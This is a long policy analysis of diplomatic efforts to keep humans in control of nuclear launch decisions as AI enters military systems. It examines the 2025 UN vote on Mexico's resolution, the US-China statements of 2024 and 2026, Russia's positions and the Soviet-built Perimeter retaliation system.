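| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
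|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| Humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons | 135 | 11 | 33 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |

Mexico's text won about as many votes as the resolution on the Prohibition Treaty, but far fewer states voted against it. At least 36 of the 45 states that voted against the Prohibition Treaty resolution did not vote against Mexico's. China and Japan, for example, opposed the Prohibition Treaty resolution in committee but abstained on Mexico's. Many governments that depend on nuclear weapons for their security evidently saw a difference between abolishing the weapons and keeping humans in charge of them. They still gave Mexico's text less support than they gave the two resolutions on AI and conventional or general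 military matters, which each passed with more than 160 votes.

The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. It kept the list of technical weaknesses by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions, the weakest support for any part of the text put to a vote. It kept the paragraph that puts the subject on the next agenda by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions, so some governments would not commit even to discussing it again. Nobody in committee asked for a separate vote on either of the first two operative paragraphs, which contain the principle of human control. A government that accepted that principle but disliked the rest could have requested one and voted in favour.

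### The reasons governments gave

France, the United Kingdom and the United States object to the resolution in one sentence of their *Explanation of vote* (2025), saying that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. They then repeat, almost word for word, their 2022 promise of human control and involvement. The American signature shows that the Trump administration still endorsed the broader formula in October 2025, even if the resolution's drafters had assumed otherwise.

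Their complaint about the text is accurate. The only specific benefits of AI mentioned in the ninth paragraph of the preamble are those it could bring to disarmament, such as better verification and transparency. The paragraph also says that nuclear applications of AI should help reduce risk, but it doesn't mention earlier missile detection, protection of networks against hackers or more time for leaders to think.

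However large those benefits are, they are a weak reason to vote against the resolution, because none of its operative paragraphs forbids a useful application. A government could install a trained model in its radar stations and still comply, as long as people kept control and oversight.

Other governments made much the same complaint without voting against the resolution, so the complaint doesn't explain much about the votes against it. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia wanted more balance and more on the opportunities of AI, but supported the resolution because it sent an important signal about human control of the decision. Switzerland would have liked the text to show how AI might help to reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a third automatic transcript. Japan abstained,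 citing the need to balance risks and opportunities, but praised Mexico's revisions and offered to continue the dialogue.

China abstained on the whole resolution and on both of the paragraphs that went to a separate vote. Its delegate praised parts of the resolution but said that some paragraphs overemphasized the security risks of military AI, touched on "sensitive issues such as nuclear command control and communication systems", and neglected legitimate concerns, particularly those of nuclear-weapon states.

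The complaint about emphasis has some support in the sixth paragraph of the preamble, the worst-drafted part of the resolution. Switzerland supported the resolution but abstained on this paragraph because it seemed to confuse general digital risks with those specific to AI, and because it might overstate the risk by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Any computer can malfunction or suffer an intrusion. The paragraph also speaks of automation bias "impacting training data and algorithmic design", although that bias is a tendency of a machine's users. But these flaws are in a list of concerns, and China could have voted against that paragraph and for the rest of the resolution.

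The objection about sensitivity is more serious, but no redrafting could have met it, because a resolution about nuclear command has to mention nuclear command. The day before the vote, while explaining its position on a Japanese disarmament resolution, China said that nuclear transparency measures should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions. The reporting in Mexico's text is voluntary, but the security exception does not cover the published doctrine. This may have bothered China, though its delegate did not say so.

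India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. It abstained because it considered AI in nuclear command a complex subject that needs further deliberation, including on concepts that governments don't yet understand in the same way. It also argued that AI could improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatize a whole technology. The concern about stigma is exaggerated, since the Assembly speaks of "possible" risks and welcomes AI for disarmament purposes. India's wish for more deliberation is reasonable, but the third and fourth operative paragraphs provide for it by calling for common understandings and putting the subject on the next agenda.

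Pakistan had the most substantive reason for abstaining. Its delegate agreed that only humans should decide on nuclear use but said that the resolution ignored dangers outside nuclear command, because AI-enabled decision support and fully autonomous systems could also cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. The text does leave those dangers out, and Pakistan has reason to care about them. The cruise missiles that India fired at Pakistan in May 2025 were not part of any nuclear command system. A rule that covers only those systems would not stop a conventional force guided by AI from setting off a nuclear crisis. A partial rule may still be better than none, and Pakistan seems to have partly agreed, because it voted for both paragraphs that were put to separate votes but abstained on the resolution as a whole.

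Pakistan also objected that nuclear-armed states have different practices on publishing sensitive information about their command systems. The Assembly allowed for these differences in the reporting clause, but again not in the request to publish. Pakistan had endorsed the three-state formula at the Seoul summit a year earlier, but that formula contains no request to publish.

Russia said the initiative was premature because states had no shared understanding of AI or human control. Israel and North Korea explained their votes on other nuclear resolutions that week, but in those statements they gave no reason for their votes on this one.

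Some supporters were also dissatisfied. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up a considerable part of the text's ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the word "possible" in the title, saying the risks were real. Zimbabwe added that its vote should not be taken as permitting any use or threat of nuclear weapons. Mexico's drafters seem to have anticipated that worry, which had already caused difficulty for the US declaration of 2023. They wrote "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" into each of the first three operative paragraphs.

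### Accepting the principle and refusing the text

The stated reasons don't fully explain why governments that already promise human control voted against, or declined to support, a mild request for it. One reason is that they had not all accepted the same principle. China, India and Pakistan spoke of decisions to use nuclear weapons, while the Assembly's request covers whole command systems. A government can sincerely support the narrower promise and refuse the wider one, especially if it wants to modernize its sensors without restrictions. This explanation is weaker for Britain, France and the United States, whose wording covers the steps that inform a decision.

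The US government also objects to the UN as a forum. The United States' *Explanation of vote* on the separate resolution about AI in the military domain says Washington will reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It calls UN attempts to determine the future of AI a gross violation of national sovereignty, but welcomes talks with other nations outside the UN. That resolution did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva, so it is hard to see how it amounted to control. The Arms Control Association links this outlook to Donald Trump's call for American dominance in AI, and considers the vote against Mexico's text consistent with it.

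That is a plausible account of the American vote, and it suggests that softer wording would not have changed it. But Britain and France neither opposed the resolution on military AI in general nor abstained from it, so they can't have had a blanket objection to discussing AI at the UN. They refused to support a UN text on AI in *nuclear* command, and their position there looks closer to China's than they admit in their explanation.

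The three governments may have worried about who controls the wording. Their own formula refers to "sovereign decisions", and they can decide what it means and change it. If they accept a demand from the Assembly, a majority without nuclear weapons can propose a stricter version the following year, and the fourth operative paragraph ensured it would have the opportunity. Washington was already tired of such votes, and in the same debate it repeated a request to take up the annual nuclear resolutions only every two or three years.

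They might also fear that repeated resolutions could become customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as binding. In the same joint statement, the three governments rejected any argument that the Prohibition Treaty contributes to customary law. They did not raise this concern about Mexico's text, so this motive is a guess, but governments that watch one disarmament text so closely would probably also notice a resolution that "demands" something of their command systems.

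A reasonable argument for leaving the matter to the nuclear-armed states is that they run the systems and know how they work, and no rule will restrain a state that rejects it. Even Australia told the committee that these states are integral to any future discussion. But a launch caused by a faulty warning would also harm other states, which gives them a claim to be heard. Zimbabwe made a related demand for accountability to the entire international community. The argument for smaller talks among the nuclear-armed states would be more persuasive if they had produced something firmer than the Assembly did. By October 2025 these states had made some short promises, with no agreed definitions and no duty to report.

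The vote is a bad sign for a broad limit. The resolution had no legal force, defined no terms, made reporting voluntary and included a security exception, yet none of the governments that would have to carry it out supported it. A treaty on the same subject would require more of them. The vote is much weaker evidence about the prospects for a launch ban. The only phrase that resembled such a ban, on systems that "autonomously initiate decisions", was in the same paragraph as a request to publish doctrines, and no government singled out the phrase for criticism in its explanation of vote.

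### After the vote

By April 2026 the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, had described the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk, but one limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The failure of the NPT review conference in May supported this assessment. The conference was an obvious place to reach the common understandings that the Assembly wanted, since all five recognized nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty. Its failure left members with no agreed conclusions on AI to build on.

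Individual governments continued to make the kind of statement that the resolution's second paragraph requests, including the American and Russian statements of 2026. In October, India again told a UN committee that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, The Tribune reported. The resolution probably deserves little credit for this, because the United States and India already held these positions before the vote. None of the three statements shows how the principle works in practice, which is the harder part of what the paragraph requests.

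The US delegation had said it preferred to work outside the UN, and the most notable US step on the subject in 2026, the understanding with China in Shenzhen, also came outside it. To find out whether the nuclear-armed states object to the principle or to the rest of the resolution, sponsors could put the clause on autonomous decisions to a vote by itself, without the list of risks or the request to publish. A government would then need a better reason than the benefits of AI to vote against it.

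## The US-China statement of 2024 and the Shenzhen summit of 2026

The US government said at the United Nations that it would rather discuss AI directly with other countries, the most important of which is China. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time their governments had said this together. Two years later Xi hosted Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Newspapers had reported that the three might agree on a rule about AI in nuclear command, but their published declaration does not contain one.

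### Two years of requests

The proposal to limit AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons came from the United States, where officials showed little interest in it before China resisted it. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, recommended such limits. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States announce them as policy. He told ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found the suggestion weird, and that a sentence stating the policy got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". Pranay Vaddi, a former Biden official, says the United States then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China.

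China was a difficult partner for this because it had long resisted nuclear arms talks. Officials from the two countries met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue the talks, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters reported that a senior US official had publicly complained about China's responsiveness, in a story carried by Asia Financial as *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In May 2024 the two governments held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva, but these apparently did not cover nuclear decisions.

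A reporter in Lima asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, what had changed since China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint two months earlier. Sullivan said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making and added only that the two sides now had this agreement, which they hadn't had at their previous summit (Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*).

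The narrower wording probably helped, and the timing may have too. Trump had just won the US election, and Shen Dingli, an international relations scholar in Shanghai, told Reuters that China wanted to ease tensions before he took office. The sentence required no concession from Beijing, so agreeing to it was an easy way to do that. Neither explanation suggests that China had become more willing to discuss nuclear weapons in general, and McGuire still describes Chinese officials as rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

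### What the two governments published

The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of Biden and Xi's meeting rather than a joint document, and the commitment is one sentence that appears in both. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents "affirmed" that humans must "maintain" control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The next sentence is about military AI in general, which they said their countries should develop "in a prudent and responsible manner" after carefully considering the risks.

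The first account from China's foreign ministry, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed" in the sentence on nuclear weapons. It omits the sentence on military AI and the US references to the risks of AI systems. Less than four hours later, a ministry spokesperson published a longer version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes the omitted material and matches the White House's wording on nuclear weapons. The omission was therefore not a sign of disagreement, although it suggests that Beijing was in no hurry to publicize the part about military AI.

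The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. Its purpose is still clear, because both governments put it in a passage about AI, and Sullivan called it a statement about the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine. As worded, it requires human control whatever kind of machine is involved, as the UN resolution later did. The two governments therefore did not have to agree on what AI is.

They did not define human control or extend the principle to warning, assessment or advice. They did not create a group of officials to work on it, set a date for another discussion or promise to share information about their command systems. They also did not put the principle in a treaty or any other legal instrument. Sullivan told reporters that the readout would state the commitment "as an agreement", but the White House did not call it one, and Vaddi does not either.

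When a reporter asked how imminent the danger was, Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was concerned about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to reach a "meeting of the minds on basically anything" in these fields. He called the commitment a place to start but said he was not predicting further steps. He answered "No, obviously not" when another reporter asked whether Trump's team had promised to carry it out.

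By this account, the sentence was useful mainly because the two governments had managed to agree on it. That is a good reason for diplomacy, but the sentence is poor evidence that either government restrained itself, because both had agreed to "maintain" an arrangement that neither was planning to give up.

### Warheads, first use and chips

Sullivan distinguished arms control, which he described as how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from nuclear risk reduction, which covers all the practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. Human control belongs to risk reduction. A president can promise to decide personally on using nuclear weapons with either 600 warheads or 5,000, so China's objections to arms reductions do not logically apply to that promise. This probably explains why the two governments could agree on the 2024 statement. But a firmer commitment would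 require regular nuclear talks, where their other disputes come up.

China's oldest objection is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each, according to an AP report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Beijing has traditionally refused to engage in arms control with either country until both make deep cuts. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese offer to stop building and then ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which is "a hard thing" for him. If he described the request correctly, the United States could meet it and still have more than 3,000 warheads, about five times as many as China.

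China's position on weapon numbers is a good reason to stay out of a treaty that limits them, but a much weaker reason to avoid talks on human control, unless Chinese officials fear that those talks will lead to arms reduction talks. They have some grounds for that fear. Trump has wanted three-way arms reductions since his first term, and US officials have usually been open about seeing smaller agreements as steps towards larger ones. If China wants to stay out of arms reduction talks, it may find it safest to keep any talks on human control very short.

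China would rather discuss no first use. It has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, and in 2024 its officials urged the other nuclear powers to do the same. China may consider a pledge about who decides on nuclear use less important than one about when the weapons may be used. If every nuclear-armed state kept a no-first-use promise, no human or machine would start a nuclear war deliberately. A false alarm could still start one, because the leader who ordered the launch would believe that the other side had already fired. No first use therefore cannot replace a rule on human control, and it does little to reduce the danger that AI brings to warning systems.

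US guarantees to allies have long included the possibility of using nuclear weapons first, which gives US officials a reason to reject a no-first-use promise. They could also object that nobody can verify such a promise and that a leader could abandon it in minutes, but this objection is weaker because it also applies to the promise on human control that they asked China to make. Each government has therefore offered the other an unverifiable promise that suits its own strategy.

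US officials worry most about the growth of China's arsenal. In 2023 the Defense Department estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher levels of readiness. Chinese academics told US scholars and retired officials that such assessments were exaggerated. In 2026 US officials also alleged that China had resumed nuclear testing, and the two governments met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings to discuss it.

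The estimate about readiness is the most relevant to AI, because a country that keeps its missiles ready to fire at short notice gains more from fast warning than one that stores its warheads separately. China may therefore want trained models in its warning systems more in 2030 than it does now. If the Pentagon is right, China has less and less time in which it could accept a broad limit without giving up much. The United States would also hesitate to limit its own warning systems while it faces a larger and readier Chinese force.

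The two countries are also rivals in AI itself. At the Lima meeting Xi complained about the US policy of "small yard, high fences", which restricts the sale of the most advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Sullivan defended the policy, saying that these chips have national security applications and that the United States did not want China to use them against it or its allies. So on the same afternoon the US side told China that both countries should develop military AI responsibly and that it would keep trying to deny China the hardware for it. The two positions are consistent, but a Chinese official might reasonably suspect that an American proposal to limit AI in nuclear systems is another attempt to hold back China's technology.

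Despite their rivalry, the two governments had co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly by the time of the Lima meeting. But those resolutions dealt with AI in general, and neither government had to expose or give up any military system to support them.

### A dialogue in September and a rumour in November

China and the United States agreed to more permanent arrangements when Xi visited the United States in September 2026. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

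Officials now had a regular meeting, which Biden and Xi had not given them, where they could take up the 2024 sentence. The incident channel might also help in a nuclear crisis, for example if one side's software mistook an exercise for an attack and its officers wanted to ask the other side about it. But the channel would have to reach the people who run the warning centres, and there is no public sign that either government designed it to do so.

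About a week before the Shenzhen summit, the South China Morning Post reported that China, Russia and the United States were in talks aimed at an agreement on controlling the use of AI in nuclear command, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). The talks covered rules to prevent automated decisions on nuclear use (a launch ban), according to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*. The teams had mostly dropped Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons as topics and were looking for subjects where compromise was possible.

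One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said that China saw progress on nuclear and strategic issues as a way to stabilize its relations with the United States as a whole, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах* (2026). The source also said that the working groups had discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a joint statement against nuclear war.

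The many outlets that repeated this report all relied on one newspaper and its anonymous sources. On the record, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the three governments were in contact about a meeting and had decided nothing, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that "a broad range of issues" was possible. Peskov also said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda. Fakti.bg described Moscow as wary of formal restrictions on nuclear command systems because they might limit its freedom of action.

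If the report was accurate, AI in nuclear command appealed to the three governments because it was an easier subject than the alternatives. A launch ban would not have required any of them to give up weapons, whereas China would not accept arms reductions and the leaders' positions on Ukraine were far apart.

### The Shenzhen declaration

The three presidents met for about 90 minutes on 19 November and issued a "Declaration toward Peace". The official English version, in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), has four numbered points. In the first three, the leaders commit to reforming the United Nations, plan to produce more refined petroleum, and agree that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on stopping the spread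 of nuclear weapons.

Artificial intelligence does not appear in the declaration. World Journal's *美中俄峰會提4點「和平宣言」重申核戰打不贏也打不得* quotes the Chinese wording of the nuclear paragraph, which has only the same two sentences. The Kremlin's Russian version covers the same four subjects, again without AI, according to the point-by-point summary in Expert's *Лидеры России, Китая и США приняли декларацию о мире* (2026). The working groups had reportedly discussed both a statement against nuclear war and a rule on AI, but only the statement was included.

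The older idea, the sentence about nuclear war, survived. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed it in 1985, and the five nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow. The invasion did not break the 2022 statement, which was about nuclear war, but the episode shows that leaders can agree on such a sentence and stop talking a few weeks later.

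The promised dialogue is the only new part of the nuclear paragraph. The leaders did not say when it would start, who would take part or what it would cover. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AI in nuclear command would fit naturally under "reducing nuclear risks", but the wording is broad enough to cover almost any other topic.

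Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions. He was correct about its legal effect, but it was unusual for a signatory to say so within hours. The main penalty for breaking such a promise is embarrassment, and his remarks reduced that penalty in advance.

The third point of the declaration also affects the prospects for a treaty. The leaders called "the principle of state consent" paramount. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, considered this pushback against international courts and norms the most interesting part of the text. The principle is compatible with binding rules, because every treaty rests on the consent of the states that join it. But a treaty on AI in nuclear command would need some way to settle accusations of cheating, and these three governments had just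 declared their dislike of being judged by outside bodies.

Xi's remarks were slightly more encouraging. He called for regular high-level exchanges and for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The Arms Control Association noted that he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. This may reflect a softer position or just courtesy from the host of a peace summit. Peskov's remark about the agenda a week earlier makes courtesy more likely.

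Trump and Xi also met separately that day. Trump told NBC that they agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. Their understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it, covers far more decisions than the Lima sentence but sets a weaker requirement, since a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. The two presidents did not include that understanding in the declaration they signed with Putin.

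### Stalled, or as far as it could go

One can see the Lima sentence as a first step that stalled. The Biden administration meant it as a beginning but left office two months later. The Trump administration kept the principle of human control in its own policy, so it had no obvious reason to let the joint commitment lapse. According to Vaddi, people outside government are focused on what the two countries would have to do to put the commitment into practice. On this view, officials still need to resume the work, and they could do so at the September dialogue.

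The more pessimistic view is that the sentence was about the most that two distrustful governments could manage. HK01's commentary *深圳《和平宣言》* (2026), which is enthusiastic about the summit, similarly suggests that the declaration's drafters deliberately avoided the arms reductions Washington had wanted and kept to risk reduction, which respected China's smaller arsenal and addressed US worries about miscalculation. The Lima sentence fits this pattern because it did not require either side to disclose anything or believe anything about the other. China's abstention on the 2025 UN resolution, which requested published doctrines, suggests that Beijing did not want to go further.

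Distrust explains well why the two countries have made no commitment that one side would have to check. To know whether China keeps humans in charge of its warning data, US officials would need to see how Chinese officers use it, and Chinese officials would need to see the same in the United States. Vaddi calls the way each military is integrating AI a well-kept secret. Neither country is likely to open its warning centres to the other while they argue about Taiwan and chips.

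Distrust between the United States and China does not explain Shenzhen well, though. The leaders could have repeated the Lima sentence, which the two countries had already agreed on, with Russia added. This would have required no inspection, no disclosure and hardly any trust. Relations were also unusually warm. Trump and Xi were holding their third substantial meeting of the year, and Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never before done as president for a visiting leader. Something other than US-China distrust must have kept the sentence out. Russian reluctance is the most likely reason, because Trump and Xi did say something about military AI when Putin was not in the room. But the evidence for that is thin, and the leaders may not have cared enough about the subject to discuss it in their 90 minutes.

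The two governments could probably have agreed to more than they have, despite their distrust. They could sign the Lima sentence as a one-article treaty, or agree in writing on what a leader must be able to do for a decision to count as human, and neither step would require them to show each other any of their systems. They have done neither in two years. The low priority they give the issue and the ease with which other disputes interrupt their nuclear talks explain this better than distrust does.

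More interruptions are possible soon. The trade truce between the two countries expires by 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States must "do the right thing" on Taiwan or risk major setbacks in the relationship. China said it dropped the nuclear talks of 2023 because of US arms for Taiwan, and a dialogue with no starting date would be even easier to drop.

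## Russia's refusals and the Perimeter system

There is little direct evidence that Russia kept AI out of the Shenzhen declaration, but doing so would fit its behaviour elsewhere. Since 2024 Russian diplomats have turned down nearly every proposal for a shared rule on military AI, nuclear or conventional. Russia also has Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for retaliating after the country's leaders are dead, which popular accounts often describe as a doomsday machine that fires by itself. But Russia's own statements and the way Perimeter apparently works make it hard to argue that Moscow won't promise human control because it has already given control to a machine.

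### What Russia has declined

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, said the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the British, French and US promise of 2022. China agreed to a narrower statement with Biden that November. That left Russia as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states without one until 2026.

Russia also voted against the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain. When the sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, returned with a second version on 6 November 2025, the Russian delegate said Russia would vote against that too, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The delegate accused the sponsors of promoting "an exclusively Western approach" and exaggerating the risks of AI. Russia believes AI can reduce errors in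 weapon systems. It also doubted the value of the three days of informal talks the sponsors wanted to hold in Geneva.

Participants in the 2026 talks discussed measures ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Russian representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures".

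In a working paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) argues that states have not agreed on what AI is, and that it would be premature even to start discussing restrictions until they share a "basic language". It says human control is desirable, but that each state should choose its form and that it is "not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control". Russia's examples of control include limiting a system's targets and area of use, being able to switch it off, testing it, training its operators, and supervising its manufacture and disposal. A government that used only some of these methods could claim to control a system that nobody watches while it runs.

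The paper is inconsistent about "reliability". Russia rejects it as a subjective, non-legal category when other states want to discuss it, but lists increased reliability among its own methods of human control. Russia's demand for definitions is also less neutral than it sounds, because it insists that all these talks proceed by consensus. Any state, including Russia, could then delay the definitions and every restriction meant to follow them.

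### The reason Russia gave in 2025

The working paper is about military AI in general. Russia gave its reasons on nuclear command on 30 October 2025, the day before a UN committee voted on Mexico's draft resolution. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate called it "counterproductive to isolate nuclear aspects of AI integration" from strategic stability, the balance of forces that leaves neither side tempted to strike first. The delegate said discussions should cover strategic stability as a whole and take place "primarily among States possessing nuclear weapons potential", because they touch on extremely sensitive matters. This differs slightly from how Russia's position is sometimes summarized, as a wish that the nuclear-weapon states discuss the matter first. The delegate added that without agreed definitions, any declarations or commitments would "inevitably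 be speculative".

The delegate's phrase therefore covers all nine nuclear-armed states, not only the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The demand about strategic stability is harder to meet than the one about participants, because a meeting of the right states would still not satisfy it if they discussed only AI in nuclear command.

It is also unclear where Russia wants these discussions to happen. All nine nuclear-armed states are members of the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva. But in its 2026 paper Russia opposes adding military AI to the conference's agenda, arguing that this would only make things worse in a body that has been deadlocked for years. The most obvious remaining forum is the one the five already have.

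### What the five have produced on AI

The five nuclear-weapon states began regular consultations in 2009. The participants are senior nuclear policy officials at the level of under secretary or deputy minister, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Potential of the P5 Process*. The chair rotates. The group issued regular joint positions until 2016 but has more recently been unable to, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

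The best-known recent joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states is their leaders' January 2022 declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought, which does not mention AI. Russia's UN mission, speaking for a group of allied states, has since called on all nuclear-weapon states to adhere to it strictly. Russia evidently sees some use in an unenforceable joint declaration.

Russia chaired the group from 2023 to the middle of 2024, according to News.ru's *Рябков анонсировал возможные контакты в формате «ядерной пятерки»* (2026). It was therefore chair when Dean made his request and could have proposed a joint statement on human control in a forum of only nuclear-weapon states, but no such statement appeared. China chaired next and focused on nuclear doctrines. Human control would have fit that topic well, but again the group published nothing on AI.

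In March 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said the five were discussing a possible meeting of experts but had not agreed to anything. Two months later he told a security forum that the dialogue had never frozen completely, but covered few topics and took place only at working level. He said it could not produce practical measures to reduce tension until the political and military situation changed, according to RIA Novosti Crimea's *В России предупредили о росте рисков войны между ядерными державами* (2026). In July the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

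In November 2026, however, Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reported, citing the Arms Control Association, that the five were holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI risks. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and its article gives no dates or results for the meetings. If the consultations exist, they may have started after July, or they may deal with AI in general without addressing how to apply the principle of human control. Either way, the five had published no joint position on AI by December 2026.

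Russia's stated reason is therefore weak. Russia said it wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves, but it had the chance to start that discussion and apparently did not take it. Its national report to the 2026 NPT conference weakens the reason further. *Messages from Moscow*, Strategic Simplicity's analysis of the report, interprets it as a clear refusal to take up nuclear risk reduction measures through the group of five.

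The other four governments share the blame for the lack of results, and any of them could have proposed a text. Ryabkov is also right that officials find it hard to agree on anything while their governments are on opposite sides of a war, but the political climate would cause the same difficulty in any forum.

### How Perimeter works

Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile-forces colonel who worked on the system and later described it to the American researcher Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman. The Soviet Union tested Perimeter in 1984 and put it on duty in 1985, when Soviet leaders feared that US missiles newly based in West Germany could reach them within minutes. A first strike on Moscow might have killed everyone with the authority to order retaliation and cut the lines to the missile crews, leaving thousands of warheads intact with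 nobody able to launch them.

By Yarynich's account, Perimeter is dormant in peacetime. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff activates it by sending a preliminary authorization to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. This is the first of three conditions for a launch. The second is that nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory, which the system checks with sensors for light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure. The third is that the crew has lost contact with the leadership. If contact remains, somebody is presumed alive to give the order, and the crew must wait for it.

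When all three conditions hold, the officers in the bunker can launch command missiles, which carry a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. As these fly over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces. The Soviet designers chose missiles for this because an attack would probably have destroyed cables and ground antennas. The United States also had command missiles of this kind, from the 1960s until 1991.

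Perimeter's existence is well established. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a 2011 interview that it was on duty. Russia keeps missiles at Yurya, north-east of Moscow, that carry no nuclear warheads and serve as back-up transmitters of launch codes. These are probably the modern version of Perimeter's command missiles.

It is less certain that the system has a human crew. The evidence is testimony, mainly Yarynich's, about a system designed in the early 1980s. Hoffman reported that Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, called the Dead Hand, and that the leadership did not adopt it. But some former Soviet officials told American interviewers in the 1990s that the system could launch the remaining missiles automatically. They may have been describing the rejected design, or using "automatic" loosely for a system in which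 machines do everything except the last step. Yarynich's account seems more credible because he worked on the system and explained it in more detail. Neither account is good evidence of how Russia has set up the system today, and nobody outside Russia can check.

More recent Russian comments support the version with a crew, though their value as evidence is uncertain. According to Knowt's *Russian thinking on AI integration*, a set of study notes and so a poor source, Karakayev calls the system that delivers launch orders automated but not automatic. According to the notes, he also rejects the idea that better AI will make duty officers unnecessary.

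### Why a state might want such a system

A reliable back-up system for launching retaliation makes it less worthwhile for an attacker to kill the leaders, whatever the exact odds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attacker believes a first strike has a 90% chance of killing the leadership before it can order retaliation. If nobody else can give the order, the chance of retaliation is 10%. Adding a bunker crew that the attacker expects to launch half the time raises it to 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5), or 55%. With a machine that always launches, it is 100%.

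Ambiguity also adds to deterrence. If the attacker thinks it is equally likely to face the crew or the machine, it would put the chance of retaliation at the average of 55% and 100%, about 78%. Russia would lower that figure to 55% by convincing the attacker that a human decides. A state that fears decapitation therefore has a reason not to explain its system.

But Russia would lose this advantage only if its enemies believed the explanation. An unverifiable promise of human control would probably not persuade US planners to risk their cities on the chance that a Russian officer would hesitate. If the promise only slightly lowered their estimate of the chance that the system is automatic, Russia would lose little. Preserving ambiguity is therefore a much better reason to refuse inspections or a description of procedures than to refuse a one-sentence promise.

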